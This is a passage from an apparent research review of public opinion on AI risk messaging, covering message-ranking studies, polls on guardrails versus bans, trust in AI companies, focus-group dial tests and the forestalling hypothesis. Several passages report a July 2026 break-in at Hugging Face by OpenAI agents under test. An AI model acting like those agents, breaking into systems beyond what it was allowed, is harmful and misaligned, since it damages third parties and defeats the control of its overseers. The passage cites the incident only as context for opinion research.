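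Messages about catastrophe can still focus on a single victim, however. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an earlier experiment based on the finding that people feel more for one individual in need than for large numbers. The most compelling story tested was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports. So extinction messages may be weak partly because of how people tell them.

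### Why ranking messages is different from measuring persuasion

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that existential risk was a weak theme, but its method answers a different question, which is how compelling people find each message relative to the others. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

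Researchers call this maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

An advantage of forced choice is that it makes people discriminate between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so if each message appears equally often, the 18 scores must add up to zero. Some messages will therefore score above zero and others below, whether all 18 are highly persuasive or none of them changes anybody's mind.

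As a hypothetical example, suppose a message about jobs made 12 more people in every 100 willing to sign a petition, and a message about extinction made 10 more willing. If most people noticed the small difference and preferred the jobs message, the ranking would put jobs far ahead, even though the extinction message worked almost as well. Measuring each message's effect would require a comparison with people who had read neither, and the ranking study had no such group. The study also relied on people's judgement of what would move them to act, and they may misjudge this.

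The ranking also depends on which themes were tested. Environmental harm ranked first in Social Change Lab's trial, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include it as a theme. A single message can also lower a whole theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

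Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the headline claim that it came last in every group is slightly too strong. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the general pattern arises because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking can't show which is right, or whether a more mundane one, such as disbelief, would fit equally well. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and want to mobilise the public behind measures to reduce AI risk. They chose a test that suited that purpose and did not intend it to measure whether people want development to continue.

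The ranking and the British trial also predate OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave warnings about loss of control a real example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports group tests from that summer that used the example, placing it after present harms such as job losses and before future catastrophe. Existential risk might rank higher today, although nobody can tell from the older results.

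### Message research for a political party

Political consultants also run experiments, usually to win elections. Blue Rose Research's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) combines polls with tests of more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos. The firm estimated how much each video increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI increased it more than videos on other topics.

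The sample script says that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that large companies plan to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then offers an "American Stability Plan" that guarantees a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, with income protected up to $250,000, along with health care and housing. Like developers' requests for oversight, the script pairs a danger with a remedy. But its remedy is economic security paid for by corporations and billionaires, and it doesn't propose testing models or blocking their release. If such a video wins votes, the job guarantee may contribute more than anything the video says about AI.

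*Polling as Propaganda*, a reply from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects that this is research on party messaging presented as a study of public opinion. That is correct about the video tests, which measured support for a party. A voter could become more supportive of the Democrats after watching the video and still want AI companies to build faster, as long as the companies paid for the damage.

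ITIF also objects to the poll questions. One asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits technology companies' profits, or helping those companies compete with the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF calls this a false choice because technology that raises productivity can raise living standards broadly. This result doesn't show opposition to AI, since the question didn't offer slower development as an option.

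ITIF goes too far when it accuses the firm of burying its most balanced result, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, beneath the finding that 69% expect AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful. Both results appear on the same slide. ITIF has a stronger objection to the claim that 75% of jobs will disappear, which it says has no credible empirical basis. Testing a false claim can accurately measure how well the claim works, but it doesn't show what people would think if they heard the truth.

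In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked people how far they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will create economic gains for everyone. About 36% expressed trust and 56% distrust. The benefit article that raised support for development in the 2024 experiment had no executive's name on it. An executive who made the same case might raise support less, although a poll about trust can't show how much less.

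### Danger messages and oversight messages

Almost all of these texts describe how good or bad AI might be, without mentioning who would test the systems or who could stop them. In the model from the previous section, a danger message raises perceived danger (H), while an oversight message is supposed to raise belief in oversight (E). Support for development fell in the 2024 experiment, as the model predicts when H rises and E doesn't.

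That result doesn't count against Amodei's approach, because the danger article didn't present a plan like his for readers to consider. But if a developer's warning lowered support by as much as the article did, the promise of oversight would have to raise support by 0.67 points on the 7-point scale just to return it to where it began. The article also made readers want federal regulation more, which may make the offer of it more attractive to them, though people can want oversight without believing that it will work.

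A search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to read a developer's own message about safety oversight. A test of whether promising oversight reassures people should also include a group that reads the promise without a warning about AI's dangers. This would show whether mentioning oversight makes people wonder what needs supervising when they have not just read about the danger.

The nearest substitutes are survey questions about whether people would accept AI development if it came with certain safeguards. The pollster specifies the safeguards, so respondents don't have to trust a company's claims about them.

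## Whether safeguards make people more willing to let AI be built

In a June 2026 survey, many American voters preferred banning more powerful AI to leaving it unregulated, but were willing to let companies build it under mandatory safeguards. When Belgian researchers gave people a government's assurances about its own AI projects, though, trust and support hardly changed.

### The same ban with two different alternatives

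The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Respondents chose between two policies at a time. One choice was between letting companies build data centres in the respondent's community with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones there. The ban won by 57% to 21%. Another choice kept the wording of the ban, but the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centre with guardrails.

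A parallel set of questions about AI itself comes closer to measuring support for development. The ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. The guardrails option would require companies to adopt safety and security measures, including protections against AI helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The full results are in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

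| Options on offer | Build without AI rules | Build with guardrails | Ban | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local data centres** | | | | |
| No rules or a ban | 21% | – | 57% | 22% |
| Guardrails or a ban | – | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No rules or guardrails | 6% | 73% | – | 20% |
| **More powerful AI** | | | | |
| No rules or a ban | 17% | – | 63% | 19% |
| Guardrails or a ban | – | 66% | 21% | 13% |
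| No rules or guardrails | 8% | 78% | – | 14% |

When the option to build came with guardrails instead of no rules, the share who chose it over a ban rose by 26 percentage points for data centres and 49 for more powerful AI. The smaller rise for data centres makes sense, because rules about AI systems don't address a data centre's electricity bills, water use or noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also suggests that people judge data centres and AI separately. In the center's national survey of June and July 2026, 61% opposed a data centre near their home, 12 points more than four months earlier. Over the same period, the shares who expected AI to affect the country badly and who thought the government had done too little to regulate it did not change significantly.

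Guardrails had almost the same effect in every political group. Support for the data centre ban fell by 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents. Democrats were more supportive of the ban to begin with, so they ended up evenly split, with 44% for the ban and 44% for a data centre with guardrails. Republicans preferred a data centre with guardrails to the ban by 54% to 29%.

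### Why the change is not proof of persuasion

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the answers down by group, shows that the same 1,007 people answered all three questions about data centres, rather than half the sample getting each version. At least 19% of them therefore chose the ban in one question but not in another, so the results don't necessarily show that safeguards won over some of the public.

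Those people could have given both answers without changing their minds. A voter who most wants AI with guardrails, but prefers a ban to no regulation, will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is guardrails. At least 29% of voters must have answered the questions about more powerful AI this way, since 63% preferred a ban to no regulation and 66% preferred guardrails to a ban.

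The survey shows that much of the support for a ban is conditional, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the 63% result that most voters want AI development to stop. But the survey can't show that a message about safeguards would make anyone more favorable toward AI.

Because the same people answered all three questions, the contrast between the questions was also easy to notice. If people answered the survey in the order the institute printed it, they reached the questions about data centres at the end, after it had already mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control. Guardrails might appeal less to people who had not just read about AI's dangers.

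The wording may also have contributed. The option without AI rules said that users would be fully responsible for illegal activity and that the companies producing the models would face no additional regulation. Some people may have chosen the ban because this sounded like a favour to the companies, then accepted a data centre once that arrangement was removed. The institute did not ask about allowing a data centre without also mentioning regulation. Annenberg's figure of 61% is a partial check. It suggests that opposition to data centres was high even without the institute's wording, although the two surveys used different formats and samples.

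It is also unclear which guardrails mattered. For data centres, the institute only listed possible guardrails, from security standards and transparency rules to job protections such as retraining. A voter worried only about unemployment could choose guardrails for the retraining, much as the job guarantee may have produced most of the effect of Blue Rose Research's political video. But job protections can't explain all of the support for guardrails, since the guardrails for more powerful AI didn't include them and still beat a ban by 45 points.

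### How the institute described its results

The AI Policy Institute advocates regulation as well as conducting polls. *New Polling*, its announcement of surveys of battleground voters, described its work as educating policymakers and the public about a need it called urgent. Its advocacy doesn't make its numbers wrong. It published every question in full, and says the results were similar when it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of them in 2023. But it sometimes claimed more than the numbers support.

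In its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the institute claimed that a data centre with guardrails draws "majority support", but the figure was 47%. Even the nine-point lead over a ban is not very secure. If the institute's 4.2-point margin of error is accurate, chance alone could produce a lead of nearly eight points.

The press release also said that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from the question in which 73% of all voters chose guardrails and 6% chose no rules. Voters could not refuse the data centre in that question. Anyone who wanted neither version could only pick the one they disliked less or say they were unsure, as 20% of all voters did. When voters could refuse, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted the data centre.

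The AI Policy Institute reasonably concluded in its report that data centres without rules are what voters oppose "most clearly". In its web summary, the institute dropped those two words and wrote that "What voters oppose is data centers without rules." This leaves out the 38% who would still refuse a data centre with rules.

### Wanting safeguards without wanting the AI

For more powerful AI, 66% of voters preferred guardrails and 21% preferred a ban. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them. At least 48% of voters must have held both views, so preferring guardrails to a ban does not necessarily mean wanting companies to keep building.

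These people may have believed that the guardrails would work, since the question described them as preventing AI from evading human control. Or they may have agreed with a reasonable-sounding statement without working out what it would forbid. If companies can't yet demonstrate control over smarter-than-human AI, the statement amounts to a ban on building it. Perhaps the safest interpretation is that most voters would let development continue under rules that work, but have not said what they would want if the rules failed.

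Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a similar combination of views about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. They surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024, and 85% of the public and 68% of the researchers wanted developers to begin implementing safeguards now.

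The two groups differed much more about whether anybody should build such systems. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build them and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. The public was less supportive of a government ban, with 31% in favour and 41% against. Apparently, some people want developers to refrain voluntarily but don't want a law requiring it.

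These answers show that almost everyone can want safeguards even when they disagree about whether to build the technology, but not whether safeguards would settle that disagreement. The survey included an experimental section, but only the AI researchers completed it, so there is no randomised comparison for the public.

The survey's subject also limits what it can show about ordinary safety oversight. The statement about safeguards didn't specify the risks or who faced them. Some respondents might have wanted to protect people from a conscious machine, which 59% of the public thought would be more dangerous to humanity than an unconscious one, while others might have wanted to protect the machine from suffering. A federal test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons wouldn't reassure people about either concern.

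### The purpose of the rules and who writes them

Developers who ask for oversight usually name both a purpose, safety, and a supervisor. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much each of these counts. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose nine times between two proposals for regulating AI, three times each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

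- whether the purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose government proposals only about 3 points more often than those from technology firms.

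These figures understate the preferences somewhat, because in about 43% of the choices both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose couldn't help either of them. Let s be the share of people who choose safety when one proposal offers safety and the other innovation. Then

0.57 × (2s − 1) = 0.12,

which gives s ≈ 0.61. So safety beats innovation by about 61 to 39 when they compete directly. The same calculation for government and firms gives about 53 to 47.

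The experiment's design may have partly produced even that small preference for government. The preference was 4 points stronger in the second subject area people saw than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average was only about 3 points, people must have had almost no preference in their first few choices. The preference for safety didn't depend significantly on the order.

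Opinion also differed between countries, more on who should write the rules than on what they should be for.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany, United States | Safety, most strongly | Government |
| Brazil | Safety, somewhat less strongly | Firms, slightly |
| South Africa | Safety, somewhat less strongly | No significant preference |
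| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference |
| China | Leaned towards safety, but not significantly (p = 0.072) | Government, most strongly |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to rules written by firms because their governments are less able to control complex technology. Across all seven countries, people clearly preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace, where they may think employers know more than officials do.

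A proposal's purpose counted for about four times as much as who wrote it, but every proposal in the experiment was a regulation, including those written by technology firms, and the features tested didn't include whether companies could ignore it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer can talk only about safety and leave the supervisor vague. People who accepted rules written by the industry would not necessarily accept a promise that a company could drop.

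The experiment also did not let people choose to stop AI or leave it unregulated. It measured which rules they would prefer, assuming that AI exists and will be regulated. Someone who wanted to halt all frontier development would have chosen the safety proposals every time, and so would an enthusiast who thought sensible rules would help the industry grow.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that seeing AI as a risk predicted whether people thought it requires regulation, but their trust in technology firms and in government did not significantly predict this. This complicates the idea that outside rules can stand in for trust, since people may want rules because the technology worries them, without having much faith in whoever enforces the rules. In the model from the second section, that would mean a high H without a high E.

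### When a government vouches for its own AI

A developer's message has to convince people that the safeguards are real, which neither of these surveys required. Researchers at the University of Antwerp tested messages of this kind in Belgium, but the messages came from a government that uses AI rather than a company that builds it.

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest ran two experiments, with 891 and 597 participants. They described three hypothetical federal projects that would use AI to find damaged roads, pick out tax returns that might be fraudulent, and follow crowds at events through people's mobile phones. All participants also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security, and that it is not always clear why an AI program reaches a decision.

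Some participants read nothing more. Others, chosen at random, also read one or more assurances.

| Experiment | Assurances |
|---|---|
| First | Independent data lawyers would supervise the projects, and a law would set out what government bodies may use AI for |
| | Decisions would always be explainable, and the government would use AI only in citizens' interest |
| | The government would use only its own data, or only anonymous data from businesses |
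| Second | Trained civil servants would review the AI's output before anyone took a final decision |
| | Civil servants would check every project for discrimination |
| | A tamper-proof record would show who had looked at the data |

The researchers then measured trust in the projects, support for them, and willingness to provide data. In the first experiment, the assurances made little difference. In the second, the texts about discrimination and data security may have had a small positive effect, but it was not robust enough for the researchers to rely on.

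People's existing attitudes mattered much more than what they read. Those who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less regardless. One participant recalled being denied benefits because a computer had switched a date between them and their mother. An assurance about explainable decisions is unlikely to outweigh that experience. Interviews also found that campaign groups seldom judged a government project on its own safeguards, and tended to generalise from past scandals instead.

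The Belgian experiments come close to the first test proposed in the second section, which compares a warning alone with the same warning followed by an offer of oversight. The result counts against the claim that supervision reassures people, but not decisively, because samples of this size can easily miss a small effect and tax inspection is very different from frontier AI. People might also respond differently to a company. One participant trusted the government's projects more than the private sector's, and if that opinion is common, developers would find it even harder to reassure people than the Belgian government did.

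Vagueness alone does not explain why the assurances failed. Some were vague, such as the promise to act in citizens' interest, but review by trained staff is a specific safeguard. The first text also promised a law and independent lawyers to supervise the projects, which resemble what Amodei and Lehane ask for. However, the government had hired the lawyers itself, and the law did not yet exist.

### Binding rules or any mention of safety

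The evidence suggests that people prefer binding safeguards to voluntary ones. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the guardrails that voters preferred to a ban on more powerful AI were mandatory. The institute also found that voters preferred compulsory government review of advanced models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. They preferred safety standards set by the government to standards that companies set and check for themselves, by 62% to 24%, although the 185 Black voters in the sample split almost evenly on this question, at 41% to 40%.

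These preferences between kinds of oversight don't show how much each kind would increase willingness to let AI be built. The most useful addition to the survey would be a question the institute never asked, which is whether people would choose a ban or a promise by companies to supervise themselves. If a voluntary promise reduced support for banning local data centres from 57% to 38%, as guardrails did, then almost any mention of safety would be enough to reduce support for a ban. If support stayed near 57%, then people care whether the rules are legally binding. Whether company promises also make people less interested in a law is a separate question.

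In the same survey, 71% supported a bill that would require companies to conduct safety tests before releasing powerful models, while 59% supported the existing arrangement, in which government experts test models in cooperation with the companies. Voters may have preferred the bill because it was compulsory or because it left the testing to the companies, so surveys need to measure the effects of "binding" and "run by the government" separately. The critics' arguments also differed slightly between the two questions.

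The case for specific safeguards is weaker than the case for binding ones. The guardrails against biological weapons and loss of control were fairly specific and popular, but the Belgian assurances were often specific too and had almost no effect. A better explanation may be that the American voters could assume the guardrails would be in place, while the Belgian participants heard about safeguards from the government that wanted to run the projects.

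Researchers have done little to test this explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4% used survey experiments, and almost none looked at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

A developer that asks for a law falls between the two cases. A law would be a stronger safeguard than the developer's own good behaviour, but the developer can't pass one, and its listeners have to decide whether it means what it says. The American survey may therefore be a better guide to how voters would feel after Congress had passed a law than to how they feel when a chief executive asks for one.

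## Whether people believe developers who warn about their own products

A chief executive who warns about his own product and asks for supervision needs people to believe both that the product is dangerous and that his company can build it safely under supervision. In focus groups in July 2026, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Surveys show that few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed. This distrust might lead people to dismiss a company's warning, or to believe the warning but dismiss its offer to manage the danger.

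### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

In a dial test, people watch or listen to a message while turning a handheld dial, or moving a slider on a screen, to show how they feel about it. A computer averages the settings each second and plots the average against the script, so researchers can see which sentences made it rise or fall. In a focus group, a moderator then asks people to explain their reactions.

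The method is good for finding weak sentences in a script but bad for estimating national opinion, because the groups are usually small. If two groups of ten people heard the same sentence, and individual scores typically varied by about 25 points on a 100-point dial, chance alone could easily make the two averages differ by 20 points.

The message-testing firm Engagious ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and a second round on 13 and 20 August. The researchers wanted a persuasive case for regulating AI. They planned to start with worries people already had, such as jobs and harm to children, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and finally propose rules.

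The first-round script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. This argument relied almost entirely on the three men's credibility, and it failed with conservatives.

The second script replaced the three executives with a real event, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were being tested. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that the resulting message worked with men and women of both ideologies.

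The researchers changed too much between rounds to show that people are persuaded by events but not by executives. They also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not found compelling, and replaced it with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. They added an admission that the dangers sound like science fiction. The second round took place at least two weeks after the first, presumably with different people, and Engagious published neither the scores nor the group sizes.

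Even if the break-in story caused the whole improvement, the speaker might not have mattered, because a prediction is harder to believe than an account of something that has happened, whoever gives it. A cleaner test would tell all participants about the break-in, but attribute the account to Altman for half of them and to an outside investigator for the rest. The experiment on AI and the environment varied the messenger and found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist, but neither messenger was selling AI.

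The first script also named all three executives together, so it is unclear which of them the conservatives doubted. Musk worked for President Trump in 2025, which might have made conservatives more willing to listen to him. Perhaps they distrusted the other two, or found catastrophe too implausible for any speaker to persuade them.

### What the groups were willing to support

The tests measured concern about AI and support for rules, but not whether people wanted companies to keep building more capable systems. The script was also unlike a developer's message. It presented regulation as necessary because the leading companies were not taking safety seriously, whereas a developer would present its request for regulation as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

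Engagious tested six policies:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. So a developer may not need to convince people of catastrophic risk to win their support for rules, and trying to convince them may frighten them for little gain.

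Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. But the audience was probably not hostile to begin with. In the survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which finished nine days before the first groups met, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

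Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. In the model from the second section, she might have a high H and a low E.

The researchers also tested an optimistic script opposing regulation, and it did badly. Participants did not believe many of its claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. This is a problem for Gavin Baker's appeal for more positive advocacy, because people who doubt an executive's warnings may doubt his promises too. It fits Amodei's view that only real benefits will restore trust, although other optimistic messages might work where this one failed.

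### How much people trust AI companies and their leaders

Anthropic (2026), itself an AI developer, commissioned the largest survey on the subject for its Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

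| Institution | Share who trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The other 85% includes people who skipped the question or said they didn't know, so not all of them expressed distrust in AI companies. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the survey is less precise than the 0.6-point margin of error implies. Anthropic had an interest in the results, which it presented alongside its own proposals for mandatory testing, but a company would have little reason to exaggerate how few people trust its industry.

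In the same survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. At most 39% trusted the federal government or state and local government to make decisions about AI, so at least 32% wanted government involvement but trusted neither level to decide. This supports the suspicion from the seven-country experiment in the previous section that people can want rules without much faith in whoever enforces them. A developer that wants to reassure people might therefore do better to propose supervision by independent experts than by a government department.

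People may want other kinds of oversight more than testing before release. When Anthropic asked what would ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm as one of their top three measures, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Independent watchdogs with real power came third, at 29%, followed by slowing AI development for safety, at 27%. Liability requires less trust than the other measures because people can sue a company without believing what it says about its intentions.

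About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. These people trusted every institution more than the general public did and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop, but 74% of them wanted government involvement, about the same as everyone else. Heavy users tend to be young, male, educated and enthusiastic about new technology, and any of these traits might explain both their trust and their support for AI development.

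In an August 2026 poll for CNBC, Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Majorities distrusted all nine executives, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. About 76% distrusted Amodei. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports distrust of 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. Gizmodo puts distrust of Altman at about 75%, but 69% is consistent with TechSpot's report that 31% trusted him.

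Amodei is the best known of these executives for warning about AI, and he scored worse on trust than Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. His warnings may have hurt his reputation, but Sundar Pichai of Google, who is not known for such warnings, scored almost as badly, with 74% distrusting him. Amodei is also less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg, and people who had never heard of him may have chosen "don't trust" as the cautious answer. The poll therefore doesn't show whether respondents disliked his message or didn't know who he was.

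These young people also do not represent all adults. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses to use AI responsibly, the highest figure for any age group. But many older Americans are distrustful too. Gallup (2026), which ran the survey with Bentley, reports that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found low trust in AI itself.

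### Competent scientists who might cause harm

None of these surveys shows whether people think developers don't understand AI, or think they understand it but can't be trusted with it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It uses a probability-based panel to compare US adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average scores for some of them. Higher scores mean a more favourable view.

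| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

People rated AI scientists close to the others on competence but well below them on trustworthiness, values and unintended consequences. They seem to think AI scientists are competent but might still cause harm. Someone who thinks this could well believe an AI scientist who says a system is dangerous but doubt that the scientist should be in charge of it.

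AI scientists scored as well as climate scientists on catching mistakes, which complicates this a little. AI scientists also include university researchers with nothing to sell, so people may think worse of company executives. The survey of climate scientists took place more than a year before the other two.

Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their opinions of AI scientists than in their opinions of scientists in general or climate scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the combined scale, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general. In 2023, the gap for climate scientists was 1.32. General distrust of AI experts is therefore a weak explanation for why the executives' warnings failed with conservatives in the dial tests. The reason may have more to do with the executives themselves, or with how conservatives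 regard predictions of catastrophe.

Walter and colleagues also examined who supported federal funding for AI research, a rough proxy for supporting AI development. In 2025, people who thought AI science was beneficial were more likely to support funding, as were those who thought AI scientists were credible and prudent. The association was about twice as strong for benefit as for credibility. Belief that AI scientists correct their mistakes had no significant association with support in 2025, although it had a small one in 2024. These are correlations, but they suggest that developers would have trouble winning support without showing people a benefit, even if people believed them.

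Dror Walter, who led the research reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, said that unease about unintended consequences calls for transparent, continuing assessment of whether AI regulation works, including companies' self-regulation. Such assessment might reassure people more than a promise would, because it would give them results to judge, but the survey did not test this.

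### Two ways distrust could affect a warning

Distrust may make a warning sound like salesmanship. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". People this suspicious might well assume that a warning is part of the scheme, perhaps a way to make the product seem powerful or to burden smaller rivals with rules. They would then disregard both the warning and the offer of oversight. In the model, H, E and their support for development would all stay the same.

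The other possibility, raised in the second section, is that people believe the warning but not the company's offer to manage the danger, so their support falls. The message would then harm developers, rather than just being useless as in the first case.

The conservatives' response to the three executives fits the first explanation. According to Engagious, participants had seen talk of future catastrophe as conjecture before the second round, and the break-in stopped it from seeming like implausible fearmongering. But people can find a claim implausible without thinking the speaker is selling something, and the summary of the tests includes no accusation by participants that the executives were doing so.

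More of the evidence fits the second explanation. Liberals found the executives fairly convincing in the first round, and some liberals in the second round expected companies to flout the rules. These may have been different people, so the tests don't show that anyone held both views. The low trust in AI companies in Anthropic's survey also fits. Respondents were judging whether the companies should make decisions, and a developer that offers to manage a danger is requesting a similar role. But the survey had no question about whether people believe what companies say about risk.

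Distrust can also make reassurance backfire, as one critic's reaction to Mark Zuckerberg shows. After Zuckerberg published an optimistic manifesto about AI in August 2026, the technology journalist Russell Brandom wrote that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn’t worried makes me more worried", according to Common Dreams.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report that people who trusted AI companies less, and people who saw greater risks, were more inclined to support restrictions on AI, including slowing development and banning advanced systems. The data came from a nationally representative US survey conducted in 2023. If distrustful people simply dismissed talk of danger as salesmanship, they would have less reason to want a ban, although they might want one for other reasons, such as protecting jobs. The survey did not record how anyone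 responded to a warning, and a general dislike of AI could produce both the distrust and the support for restrictions.

Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support both slowdowns and bans. This counts against the idea that people will let development continue if they trust whoever supervises it. Some people who trust the government may want it to stop the work rather than supervise it. But the survey didn't offer supervised development as an option, and the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many would have chosen it.

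The salesmanship explanation may also matter less as real incidents accumulate. People can believe that the Hugging Face break-in happened without trusting Altman, and it makes his warnings easier to believe. But the agents involved were OpenAI's, so the break-in also gives people a reason to doubt that his company can control what it builds.

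## Whether voluntary safety commitments weaken demand for law

According to the forestalling hypothesis, a company that promises to supervise itself may persuade people that a law is unnecessary. But the company also signals that there is a problem to solve, so its promise could instead make people want a law that binds every company.

Researchers have tested both possibilities using companies' promises about plastic, insecticides and eggs. The results are mixed, and the more recent experiments found small effects or none. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI companies' promises in 2025 or 2026, so whether these findings apply to AI depends on how closely AI companies resemble retailers and soft-drink makers.

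### How a promise could prevent a law or lead to one

Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford University, explained the forestalling hypothesis in an article for the university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). The hypothesis is that a company may do more than the law requires in order to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that it is already solving the problem, so they see no need for burdensome rules.

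In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), interviewees from companies that work with AI said companies go beyond existing rules partly to prepare for stricter ones and partly to show regulators that self-regulation is enough. One interviewee saw a reason to do less, because a future law might conflict with what the company had already built.

Seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggested that the commitments might guide later law or "perhaps forestall regulation", since Congress would feel less urgency if companies were behaving well on their own.

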